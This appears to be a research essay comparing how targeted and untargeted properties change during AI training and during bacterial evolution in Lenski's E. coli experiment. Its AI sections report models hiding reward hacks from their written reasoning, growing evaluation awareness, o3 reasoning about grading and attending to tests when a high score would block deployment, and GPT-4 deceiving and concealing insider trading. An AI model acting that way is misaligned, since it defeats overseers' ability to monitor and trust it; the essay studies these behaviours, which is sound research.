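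Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, suggest that a model which learns to treat its grader as separate from the task can escalate from small shortcuts to concealing its intentions. This may well happen, but the UK results make it hard to regard escalation as a regular consequence of hacking. Apollo Research and OpenAI had tracked a related side effect, in which a model's preferences shifted towards whatever its grader liked during reinforcement learning. vigji (December 2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, looked for the same effect in Olmo 3 and didn't find it.

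Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Applying it at closely spaced checkpoints could help distinguish misconduct that the reward indirectly favours from misconduct whose frequency merely drifts.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a different kind of side effect. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been affecting the model's written reasoning. Developers generally want this reasoning to be candid because they read it to find out what a model is doing. The penalty could train the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts, even if it kept taking them.

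Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, open discussion of shortcuts, which Google measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often as before. It was a small experimental run and didn't contribute to any released model.

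The percentages measure different things. If the 26% rise reflects the actual number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned ones would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% fall therefore probably came mostly from the model writing less about hacking, and only partly from its admitting to hacking less often.

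In this run, the penalty targeted talk of shortcuts, and as a side effect, the share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose. The comparison with the other run is reasonable evidence that the penalty caused this change. But Google gives figures only for the beginning and the end, so we can't tell whether the share rose steadily or in a single jump.

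## Situational awareness and deception across model sizes and training stages

Most experiments on misconduct measured it at only a few points in training. Researchers have measured evaluation awareness more extensively, in dozens of open models of different sizes and at every stage of one model family's training. It is the best-studied part of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. No known reward encourages evaluation awareness, so under Christiano's rule it could change abruptly.

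### Reading the activity and counting the words

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, used probes to separate test prompts from ordinary ones in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Later studies of model size build theirs from the same 203 pairs of short prompts, in which one half implies a test and the other implies ordinary use. At each layer, the model represents every token as a long list of numbers, and the probe is the difference between two averages of these lists:

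v = (mean activity on test prompts) − (mean activity on ordinary prompts)

To score a new prompt, researchers multiply its activity by v, entry by entry, add up the results and average over the tokens. They then summarise the scores on many new prompts by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a simple meaning:

AUROC = P(a random test prompt scores higher than a random ordinary prompt)

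Suppose a probe gives three test prompts scores of 5, 4 and 2, and two ordinary prompts scores of 3 and 1. The test prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value of 0.2 means the order is mostly reversed, so the probe separates the prompts as well as one with 0.8.

The other common method is to count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it might be in a test. This misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained coding models to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often when a prompt looked like a test. They then removed every detected mention of testing from the reasoning. One model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often on test-like prompts,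 and another used them 65 points more often.

The two methods can also give different results for the same prompt. In the six models that *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* examined, the correlation between the probe's score and what the model said was below 0.19 at every layer, so we can infer little about one measure from a rise in the other.

### The dispute over model size

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied probes to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported a power law. For a model with N parameters, that means:

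|AUROC − 0.5| = cN^b

Here c and b are positive constants. If this is right, a property that nobody trains for grows smoothly with model size, and developers can forecast it.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used the same training pairs and the same test prompts on 11 models and found no such law within any family. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, provide a third set of probe scores, on a subset of the same test. Each figure is the AUROC at the model's best layer, from the smallest model to the largest:

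| Family (billions of parameters) | Manek | Nayan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32) | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 | not tested |
| Gemma 2 (2, 9, 27) | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 | 0.687, 0.707 (2 and 9 only) |
| Llama 3.2 (1, 3) | 0.873, 0.694 | 0.860, 0.696 |
| Gemma 3 (1, 4, 12) | not tested | 0.680, 0.755, 0.810 |
| Qwen3 (0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14) | not tested | 0.718, 0.750, 0.748, 0.727, 0.684 |

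Some of this variation is noise. With 200 prompts of each kind, as in Manek's test, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024, so the difference between the two largest Qwen 2.5 models is too small to distinguish from noise. The drop in AUROC from 0.792 at 3 billion parameters to 0.690 at 7 billion is about four times that error and is harder to dismiss as noise.

Manek's main explanation for the conflict is that the earlier work sampled too few sizes per family. This can mislead, since someone who tested only the 0.5B and 14B Qwen models would report a rise, while the 3B and 32B models alone would show a fall. But it only partly describes what Chaudhary and colleagues did, since they tested five sizes of Gemma 3. Their other models outside the Qwen family were two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Phi-3 and one GPT-OSS model. Half of their ten non-Qwen models were therefore Gemma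 3, the only family in the table whose scores clearly rise with size.

Excluding Qwen matters at least as much. Chaudhary and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 but left it out of the main analysis because its awareness appeared in unusual layers and other researchers had reported that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions during training. They report in an appendix that awareness in these models didn't increase with size. Leaving them out makes the trend look more general than it is, even if there was an independent reason to do so.

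That reason looks weak for this test. The earlier reports of contamination concerned mathematics benchmarks. Manek gave each model the first 60% of each of 50 test questions and measured how closely its continuation matched the rest. The overlap was low in every family, between 0.11 and 0.16 on a scale from zero to one. The test questions were also harder for the models to predict than similar questions from the same collection, whereas memorised questions should be easier. The models' training data may still have included text about AI evaluations in general, which neither check would detect.

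The studies also chose the best layer differently. Chaudhary and colleagues took the layer whose AUROC was furthest from 0.5 in either direction, while Manek took the layer with the highest AUROC. A layer that scores 0.2 is therefore strong evidence of awareness in the first study but not in the second. Layers below 0.5 can't be rare, because the average over all layers was below 0.5 in several of the models that Nayan and colleagues probed. Scores also depend on formatting, and GPT-OSS-20B's best score dropped substantially when Chaudhary and colleagues changed only the template that wraps a prompt.

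The choice of model families probably explains most of the conflict. Even the rise in Gemma 3 can't continue as a power law, because the distance from 0.5 can't exceed 0.5. A power law fitted to its scores at 1 and 12 billion parameters would reach that ceiling at about 107 billion.

The upward trend may also come from probes detecting format rather than awareness, since test questions usually have rigid layouts and lettered options. To separate the two, Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built a set of prompts that includes real users' requests rewritten as benchmark items and test material in a casual style. On these prompts, Nayan and colleagues' probes scored 0.745, 0.673 and 0.728 for the same three Gemma 3 models, and the upward trend disappeared.

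The resulting curves are irregular, with neither a smooth trend nor a single jump. The loss that pretraining optimizes can also change irregularly with model size when it is measured on a small sample of text. To check for contamination, Manek measured the perplexity of each Qwen 2.5 model, which is e raised to the power of the loss. On 100 comparison prompts, perplexity was 24.9, 19.2, 22.4, 24.0, 19.0 and 22.3, from the smallest model to the largest. On 100 prompts from the awareness test, it fell more regularly, from 51.2 to 26.3, with one slight rise. Irregularity on a narrow test is therefore weak evidence that a property is untargeted.

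### Training matters more than size

Nayan and colleagues also asked 37 open models whether conversations came from tests or from real use. Models with up to 2 billion parameters did little better than guessing, and the best model reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. A tenfold increase in size raised AUROC by only about 0.07. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, raised it by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. If the size trend held over a wide enough range, a model would have to be 5 to 270 times larger to match that gain.

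This makes the stages of training a better place to look for sudden change. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) gave OLMo-3 checkpoints 444 harmful or adversarial requests, collected eight answers to each, and had another model flag reasoning that considered whether the request might be a test. At the end of pretraining, only about 1.2% of the reasoning was flagged. The rate was already high when they first measured it during supervised fine-tuning, and it drifted down slightly over the rest of that stage. It then fell with preference training (on pairs of preferred and rejected answers) and rose again with reinforcement learning.

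*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* measured the same stages with a different judge and 1,000 prompts from a test of honesty. The share of answers with any sign of spoken awareness was:

| After | OLMo-3 7B | OLMo-3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Preference training | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Both studies found a large increase in the rate with supervised fine-tuning. Preference training lowered the rate in the smaller model but not in the larger one.

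The fine-tuning data explain much of the increase. OLMo-3 learned to imitate answers written by DeepSeek-R1, another company's reasoning model. On the safety prompts that Bharadwaj and Kirk examined, 21% of those answers mentioned that the prompt might be a test. Mentioning a possible test was therefore part of the training objective at this stage, although evaluation awareness had looked like the best candidate for an untargeted property. These mentions increased most sharply when they became part of the objective.

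Preference training is more puzzling. The preferred answers mentioned testing 8% of the time and the rejected ones 1.6%. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the rate fell because 8% is still lower than the 21% in the earlier data. A reader objected in the comments on *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* that the absolute rate shouldn't matter. If mentioning a test were an independent yes-or-no feature of each answer, this kind of training would end at:

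log-odds after = log-odds before + (1/β) × ln(odds in preferred answers / odds in rejected answers)

β is a positive constant that limits how far training moves the model. The ratio here is about 5.3, so mentions of testing should have become more common. The objection seems right, and it means that something else about the preferred answers probably pushed the rate down. In that case the fall is a genuine side effect, moving against the part of the objective that concerned mentions of testing.

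The model may have stopped mentioning tests without becoming worse at recognising them. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, probes could already separate test prompts from ordinary ones after pretraining. They improved markedly after supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same. The probe direction also hardly changed after fine-tuning, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between the later stages.

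### Where the jumps fall

In OLMo-3, spoken awareness jumps when the training objective changes and shifts much more gradually within each stage. Over ten checkpoints of reinforcement learning, from step 50 to step 2,300, the rate rose unevenly by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) had earlier found that spoken awareness roughly doubled between the releases of OLMo-3 and OLMo-3.1, which differ only in that OLMo-3.1 had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Comparing only the two releases could make this rise look like a jump.

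The jumps between stages may also come partly from the sampling interval. Preference training has a single public checkpoint, so the fall could have been spread over the whole stage. The increase with supervised fine-tuning had already happened by the first checkpoint measured, around step 1,000. cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* repeats the start of that stage and saves the model every 25 steps up to step 100, which should allow a much closer look.

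The count also combines different kinds of suspicion. Some of the flagged reasoning is about whether a user is testing the AI's limits. That is a reasonable thought about a harmful request, and it differs from recognising a developer's evaluation.

OpenAI's o3 is a cleaner example of awareness growing as a side effect. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes a stretch of reinforcement learning that targeted only capabilities and included no alignment tests. Over that stretch, the share of o3's answers to alignment tests that described the task as an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

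Those two figures come from an early and a late checkpoint, so they don't show how abrupt the rise was. The researchers also tracked a broader habit they call metagaming, or reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task's story. In a test that gives the model an incentive to falsify a log, metagaming increased steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. The researchers suspect that thinking about how a task is graded generally helps a model earn reward, in which case metagaming would be correlated with what training optimizes.

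A test of deliberate underperformance supports this idea. The model was told in its prompt that it was being evaluated. In one version, a high score would block its deployment, and in the other, a low score would. The model mentioned evaluation more as training progressed only when a high score would block deployment, so its attention to the test depended on the consequences of its score.

Larger changes came between the end of this stage and the release of o3, a period that included safety training. Metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in the log test and rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in the underperformance test. In a test with an impossible coding task, it fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says that some of the alignment training his group carried out with OpenAI at least doubled evaluation awareness.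 A new objective can evidently shift the same behavior in opposite directions on different tests, and a single average would hide this.

### Deception with and without a reason

Deception depends on a related skill, keeping track of what somebody else believes. Hagendorff (2023), in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, compared ten models on short stories. In one, a burglar asks which of two rooms contains an expensive item, and the prompt says the model wants to prevent the theft. The deceptive answer is to point to the wrong room.

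GPT-2 XL gave the deceptive answer about 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, and a late version of GPT-3 averaged 63%. ChatGPT gave it 90% of the time in the room story and 98% in a similar one about labelled boxes. GPT-4 reached 98% and 100% respectively. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a leap and says its cause is still unclear. The cause could be model size, memorised text or newer training methods such as learning from human feedback.

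The test's design makes any jump in deception look larger. Each model had two options and always gave the more likely one, so a model whose probability of deceiving rose from 45% to 55% on every question would go from never deceiving to always deceiving. All the versions of a story also had the same structure, so a model's answers to them could change together.

In a harder version of the stories, the burglar expects a trick, so telling the truth deceives him. An early GPT-3 model chose the deceptive answer 48% of the time, again about the rate expected from guessing. ChatGPT chose it only 6% and 3% of the time in the two stories, apparently because it gave the answer that fits the simpler version. A researcher who had used only these harder stories would have wrongly reported that the ability to deceive had collapsed. GPT-4 chose the deceptive answer 12% of the time in the room story, and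 70% when told to reason step by step.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, accepts that newer models are better at these tasks but argues that an ability to deceive when given a reason isn't evidence that a model has a deceptive aim of its own. The prompt describes what each party knows and supplies a goal that only deception can achieve. Similarly, a person who reads out a misleading script may deceive the listener, but the plan came from whoever wrote the script.

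This objection also changes what we can learn about Christiano's rule from Hagendorff's result. The leap is in following a prompt's stated goal and reasoning correctly about a situation, which are both close to what post-training rewards. Safety researchers worry about a side property, the tendency to deceive without being given a reason, and Hagendorff says his study can't measure how inclined models are to deceive in general.

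In a test that comes closer, he removed the burglar and the goal, so that a visitor simply wanted to see the expensive item. ChatGPT and GPT-4 still gave misleading answers 17% of the time on average. For GPT-4, the rate was 0.4% in the room story and 23% in the box story, and a prompt encouraging ruthless self-interest raised these rates to 60% and 91%. He tested only these two models, so the results can't show whether the tendency appeared suddenly.

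In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that stronger evidence would have to show strategic deception, in which a model pursues an objective, represents that misleading someone would advance it, and chooses its answer for that reason. One way to check is to change what the model stands to gain and see whether the deception changes too. They classify as strategic deception a well-known experiment in which GPT-4 traded on inside information and then hid it. Shkolnikov replies that the prompt had supplied the role and the pressure to make money. The behavior could still be dangerous, since a user could also supply such a role. But an aim would clearly be an untargeted property only if neither the prompt nor the training data supplied it, and no study has followed such an aim across model sizes or training stages.

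### Awareness and general capability across releases

Outsiders can mostly compare only finished releases of the newest closed models. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked such models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.80 to 0.83 across three OpenAI models, and from 0.76 to 0.88 to 0.89 across three from Anthropic. Nearly all of Anthropic's gain came between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is also a larger model.

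The choice of questions could also produce steps of this size. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions can understate a model's AUROC by up to 0.08, which is more than the total gain across the OpenAI models. They avoided this by choosing the best questions for each model.

Spoken awareness seems to have changed more sharply. *Where We Are on Evaluation Awareness* reports it in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5, up from 1 to 3% for earlier models. But Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that it also grew during that model's training, from 20% to 80%, evidently on a different set of tests.

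For comparison, the Epoch Capabilities Index measures capabilities, which developers do want. The research group Epoch AI compiles it by merging many benchmarks into one scale.

The index averages many skills, and a trend drawn through the best score so far can never fall. Both help it look smoother than evaluation awareness. An awareness score covers one narrow skill in one model, and it can fall from one release to the next. A fairer comparison would plot the highest awareness score so far against the index, using the same models and an equally broad set of awareness tests. Li and colleagues don't compare their awareness scores with a capability index, so their results can't show which of the two changes more abruptly.

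## Selected and unselected traits in evolving bacteria

Bacteria offer a better test of Christiano's rule than the evolution of humans from apes. They go through thousands of generations in a few years, and biologists can measure both their fitness, which natural selection raises, and traits such as cell size, which may change only as a by-product. Biologists can therefore compare a target and a side property in the same populations over the same period, which published data on AI models rarely allow.

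### How selection changes a trait indirectly

Many genes affect more than one trait, so selection on one trait often changes others. Biologists call this a correlated response and usually describe it with an equation that Russell Lande published in 1979:

Δz = Gβ

Δz lists how much the average of each trait changes in one generation. β lists the strength of direct selection on each trait, meaning how much relative fitness rises with one more unit of that trait when the others stay the same. G is a table of inherited variation. For two traits, the equation becomes:

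Δz₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

G₁₁ and G₂₂ are the inherited variances of the two traits. G₁₂ is their covariance, which is positive when genes that increase one trait tend to increase the other.

Suppose a bird species benefits from longer wings, but tail length doesn't affect its fitness. Each extra millimetre of wing raises fitness by 5%, so β₁ = 0.05 and β₂ = 0. If G₁₁ = 4 and G₁₂ = 2, wings lengthen by 0.2 mm per generation and tails by 0.1 mm. If selection on wings doubles or stops, both traits respond in the same generation. As long as G stays constant, tails change half as much as wings, so the two traits have the same abruptness even though selection acts only on wings.

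The logarithm of average fitness rises by roughly β₁Δz₁ + β₂Δz₂ each generation, which here is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, or about 1%. In this theory that sum can't be negative, while an unselected trait can move in either direction and reverse. Similarly, in idealized gradient descent the training loss can't rise, but an untargeted property can move either way.

An unselected trait can also change pace by itself when selection acts on several others. If genes for longer beaks tend to shorten tails, selection for longer beaks could cancel the effect of selection for longer wings on tails. Once beaks reached their best length, tails would start to grow by a steady 0.1 mm per generation, while wings kept lengthening at the same rate as before. For tail length to jump, G itself would have to change quickly, as happens when a population starts with no inherited variation.

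### Twelve populations and a freezer

Richard Lenski began the best-known experiment of this kind in 1988, with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Each grew from a single cell of the same strain, so every entry in G was zero at the start, and all later variation came from new mutations. These bacteria don't exchange genes, so each beneficial mutation stays in the lineage where it arose.

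Lenski describes the experiment's routine in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*. Every day, researchers move 0.1 ml of each culture into 9.9 ml of fresh medium. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, over about 6.6 generations, until they run out of glucose. The team froze samples every 100 generations in the early years and every 500 later. Frozen bacteria stay alive, so researchers can revive them decades later and make them compete with their ancestors.

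They calculate relative fitness from such a competition:

w = ln(growth of the evolved bacteria) / ln(growth of the ancestor)

If the evolved bacteria multiply 150-fold in a day while the ancestor multiplies 50-fold, w is about 1.28.

Any inherited change that helps a cell leave more descendants under this routine can spread, so fitness is the closest thing to a training objective, although the researchers do not select bacteria for any particular trait. They also measured average cell volume, which they had not set out to change.

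### Smooth curves and sudden steps

Lenski and Travisano (1995), in *Dynamics of Adaptation and Diversification*, followed fitness and cell size in twelve populations for 10,000 generations. In all twelve, both rose quickly for about 2,000 generations and hardly changed after 5,000. On average, cell size rose by 0.44 femtolitres (a femtolitre is a thousandth of a trillionth of a litre) and fitness by 0.48. A simple curve with this shape described both.

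In the population they examined most closely, this curve explained 99% of the variation in cell size over time but only 70% of the variation in fitness. Cell size, which nobody was selecting for, therefore had the smoother record. This is probably because cell size is easier to measure than fitness, so the difference doesn't show that fitness itself changed less smoothly.

Those fitness measurements were 500 generations apart. When Lenski and Travisano measured fitness in the same population every 100 generations, with ten repeats each time instead of three, the first 2,000 generations looked quite different. Fitness stayed flat, jumped, stayed flat again, and jumped twice more. A three-step model explained about 96% of the variation.

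The jumps occur because a new mutation begins in one cell among millions. Suppose the odds that a randomly chosen cell carries it grow by 10% each generation. The mutation then takes about 146 generations to spread from one cell in ten million to 10% of the population, and only 46 more to reach 90%. The population's average therefore barely changes for most of that time, then changes rapidly. A rare reward hack can spread through a language model's answers in the same way.

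A mutation that affects both fitness and size moves them together. If it adds a to a cell's fitness and b to its volume, and a share p of the population carries it, then:

change in average fitness = a × (change in p)

change in average volume = b × (change in p)

Both averages follow the spread of the mutation, so they jump at the same time and equally abruptly. In Lande's equation, G is zero while all the cells are identical, grows as the mutation spreads, and returns to zero once every cell carries it.

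Elena, Cooper and Lenski (1996) found jumps in cell size. Their paper, summarized on the website of the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE), covers one population over 3,000 generations. Scientific American's *Score One for Punk Eek* reports that they measured size every 15 days, or about every 100 generations. Average size hardly changed for a few hundred generations, then jumped by almost 30%, leveled off, and jumped again. The researchers attributed the jumps to rare beneficial mutations sweeping through the population.

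So both fitness, which was selected, and size, which wasn't, look smooth in widely spaced samples and step-like in closely spaced ones. This is strong evidence against a general version of Christiano's rule, though it doesn't show that the steps in size and fitness are equally steep. Size measurements are less noisy, so a step in size can be obvious while an equally sharp step in fitness is hard to see. Researchers who measured both traits with the same number of repeats could easily conclude that size had jumped and fitness hadn't.

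### What the sampling interval can hide

The steps in the 1996 result are real, because the population spent long periods nearly unchanged and short periods changing fast. Critics said that the jerkiness came from sampling too often, and that less frequent samples would have shown gradual growth. They were right that less frequent samples would have looked gradual, as the earlier smooth curves demonstrate, but those samples would only have concealed the steps.

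Long gaps between measurements can hide real jumps as well as create false ones. Suppose fitness starts at 1.0 and jumps by 0.1 at generations 300, 800 and 1,300. Measurements every 500 generations would give 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.3, which looks like a steady climb to a plateau.

*Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution* (2024) points out that beneficial mutations in this experiment are common enough for several lineages to carry different ones and compete, so the word "rare" in the 1996 explanation needs some qualification. A beneficial mutation can therefore die out because a better one is spreading in another lineage. Lenski also reports that the early fitness curves suggested about 3.7 sweeps per population in the first 2,000 generations, while genome sequencing later found about 7.5 mutations. Some of these mutations may have had no effect, but others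 probably spread together or improved fitness too little to show as a step.

Lenski (2017), in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, limits the step-like pattern to roughly the first 2,000 generations, when individual mutations had large effects. Later mutations brought smaller gains, and many small, overlapping gains add up to a smoother curve, as they do in a language model's loss. Selection acted on fitness throughout, so its presence can't explain why the curve became smoother.

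The critics' objection was part of a larger debate about punctuated equilibrium, Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge's 1972 proposal that species in the fossil record stay much the same for long periods and then change over relatively few generations. The bacteria show that ordinary selection on new mutations can produce a similar pattern. Eldredge cautioned that he and Gould had meant to explain animals that reproduce sexually, in which evolution works quite differently. More basically, the fossil record is of limited use for testing Christiano's rule because it contains no measure of fitness to compare with the changes in shape and size.

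### Whether selection favoured larger cells

Cell size is a good test of the rule only if selection wasn't favouring larger cells directly. To check this, Lenski and Travisano compared two slopes of fitness against cell size. Within each population over time, fitness rose by an average of 1.06 for each extra femtolitre. If larger cells directly caused this rise, populations with larger cells should also have been fitter at any one time, by about the same amount per femtolitre. The slope across populations was only 0.19, not significantly different from zero.

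They concluded that size and fitness were not rigidly connected and that the relationship between them had come to differ between populations. This also casts doubt on the assumption of a constant G, which makes unselected traits so predictable in the bird example. Different mutations can raise fitness by the same amount but affect size differently.

Later results make it harder to call cell size a mere by-product. Stanek, Cooper and Lenski (2009), in *Identification and dynamics of a beneficial mutation in a long-term evolution experiment*, searched one population for mutations that increased both size and fitness. The one they found, near genes involved in building the cell wall, raised the ancestor's fitness by about 5% and spread through the population between generations 500 and 1,500. Mongold and Lenski showed in 1996 that faster growth alone couldn't explain the larger cells. Grant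 and colleagues found in 2021 that size and fitness were still correlated after 50,000 generations, and suggested that larger cells are beneficial in this environment.

On the four-level scale from objective to free property, cell size is therefore best described as a correlate, and selection may even favour it to some extent. Resistance to osmotic stress, the strain on a cell when the saltiness of its surroundings changes, may be further from the objective. Philippe and colleagues (2009) took two mutations that had spread in the experiment and put them into otherwise identical bacteria. Both raised fitness, made the cells rounder and larger, and lowered their resistance to this stress. Because the mutations affected all of these properties at once, resistance would have fallen in step with the rise in fitness as each mutation spread.

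Cell size evolved less repeatably than fitness. After 10,000 generations, the spread between populations was 30% of the average change in size but only about 10% of the average gain in fitness. Travisano and colleagues found that populations in the same environment reached similar fitness whatever their history, while history and chance had more influence on size. Unselected traits may therefore be harder to predict from one run to the next without changing any more abruptly within a run.

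Traits can also change gradually while selection acts on growth. *Conserved rod-to-spherical shape transitions in Escherichia coli through primordial experimental adaptations* (2026) describes six lineages of *E. coli* grown in a medium rich in tiny droplets of fatty acid. Researchers measured cell shape every 100 generations. The cells were noticeably rounder by about generation 300, differed significantly from the ancestor in shape and length from about generation 500, and kept getting rounder over the rest of the 1,000 generations. Rounder cells may have had an advantage in that medium, so shape, like size, may itself have been under selection.

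### Selecting for size directly

Some experiments have selected directly for cell size, which comes closer to the ideal comparison of one trait with and without selection. Yoshida, Tsuru and colleagues (2014) used a machine that sorts cells by how they scatter light in *Directed evolution of cell size in Escherichia coli*. Every day they kept the smallest 1% of the cells and let them multiply overnight. A control population grew under similar conditions without being sorted by size.

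The control's size distribution stayed about the same. In the selected population, average size began to fall only after 190 generations, and by generation 288 it was 2.2 times smaller than in the control. Nearly all of the change came in the last third of the experiment. Even if size fell steadily during that period, each tenth of the experiment within it would account for about 29% of the change, compared with 10% if size had fallen steadily throughout. Direct selection made the trait change much more, but the change was still uneven. The researchers sequenced the selected population's genome and found only one mutation.

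In *Cell Sorting-Directed Selection of Bacterial Cells in Bigger Sizes*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023) selected for larger cells in three populations over ten rounds. Only one population clearly responded. Its share of cells above the size threshold fluctuated for the first six rounds, then climbed to 33% by the end. It had acquired a mutation in a protein that helps cells separate after they divide.

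The result was long chains of unseparated cells. The sorting machine can't distinguish a large cell from a chain, so chains passed as large cells. Yoshida and colleagues had the same problem when they first selected for larger cells and found that the individual cells within the chains were no bigger than before. This is a biological version of reward hacking. After they changed the method to isolate single cells, they got longer cells within 139 generations.

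We can't compare these results exactly with Lenski's. The experiments used different strains and measured size in different ways, and the sorted populations shrank to between 20 and 2,000 cells at each round. Selection for the smallest 1% is also extremely strong. Still, in both experiments the selected trait showed little lasting change for most of the run and then moved quickly, as we would expect if the change depended on a suitable mutation arising. If being a target made a trait change smoothly, size should have responded steadily from the start.

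In *Experimental evolution of cellular miniaturization reveals a putative mechanism* (2026), researchers selected yeast for small size, so fitness in ordinary growth competitions was a side property rather than the target. Fitness fell during the first 200 generations, recovered by about generation 250, dropped sharply until about generation 500 and then mostly levelled off, ending about 8% below the ancestor's. Fitness can therefore rise steadily in one experiment and move erratically in another, depending on what is being selected. This is the best support in these experiments for a difference between targets and side properties, though the difference is as much in reversals of direction as in abruptness.

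### Two ways to calculate fitness

The smooth long-term rise in fitness could in principle come from the way Lenski's team calculates it. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, compare two common formulas. For bacteria that compete with their ancestor for one day:

fitness per cycle = ln(evolved growth) − ln(ancestor's growth)

fitness per generation = ln(evolved growth) / ln(ancestor's growth) − 1

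The second is Lenski's measure minus one. The two can rank populations' fitness differently because the ancestor's growth depends on its competitor. Suppose population A multiplies 150-fold while the ancestor multiplies 50-fold, and population B multiplies 100-fold while the ancestor multiplies 35-fold. A has the larger advantage per cycle (1.10 versus 1.05), but B has the larger advantage per generation (0.30 versus 0.28).

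Fink and Manhart recalculated competition results from the long-term experiment with both formulas. Both gave the same long-term trend, so the smooth rise doesn't depend on which formula is used. But the rankings of the twelve populations differed at almost every time point, and the two formulas gave different populations as the fittest overall. In a simulation with invented but plausible changes in growth, fitness levelled off early under one formula and kept rising under the other, so the two formulas need not give the same trend.

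The recalculation concerns the long-term curve and doesn't directly test the steps in the first 2,000 generations. But both formulas use the same cell counts, so a mutation that quickly takes over a population should produce a step with either formula.

### The population that learned to use citrate

The most dramatic change in the experiment was that one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate when oxygen is present, which *E. coli* normally can't do. At first sight, this is what Christiano's rule predicts. The growth medium contains citrate to help the bacteria take up iron, and it has about twelve citrate molecules for every glucose molecule. The ability evolved after about 31,000 generations. By generation 33,000, descendants that could use all of the citrate dominated that population.

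Fitness seems to have been changing very slowly at the time. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested a power law that earlier researchers had fitted to the first 50,000 generations:

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

Here t is the number of generations. An alternative formula, the kind of curve that levels off, sets an upper limit on fitness:

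w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4,431)

The power law predicted a further gain of 3.9% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, and the alternative predicted 1.3%. The actual gain was 5.1%, closer to the power law's prediction.

According to the power law, about half of the fitness gained in the first 33,000 generations came in the first tenth of that period, and less than 3% came in the last tenth, when citrate use took off. A graph would show fitness, the target of selection, nearly flat by then, while citrate use, a side property, suddenly appeared.

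But the fitness curve and the citrate ability come from different populations. Bacteria that feed on citrate can't go through the standard competitions, so Lenski and colleagues left that population out of the later measurements, along with two others. The fitness curve is smooth partly because it excludes the population where the leap occurred. With so much new food, that population grew much larger, and its reproductive success under the daily routine may well have jumped too.

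### Why it took 31,000 generations

The ability to use citrate developed in three stages. First, earlier mutations made it more likely to evolve. Then the bacteria duplicated a stretch of DNA, which placed a copy of a citrate transporter gene next to a switch that is active when oxygen is present. This let them use a small part of the citrate. Further mutations improved the ability, including one that helped the cells keep exchanging other molecules for citrate.

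Much of the evidence for the first stage comes from restarting the population from frozen samples. In these trials, only bacteria from generation 20,000 or later evolved the ability again, and they did so rarely. This suggested that the duplication had been of little use until other mutations made it valuable.

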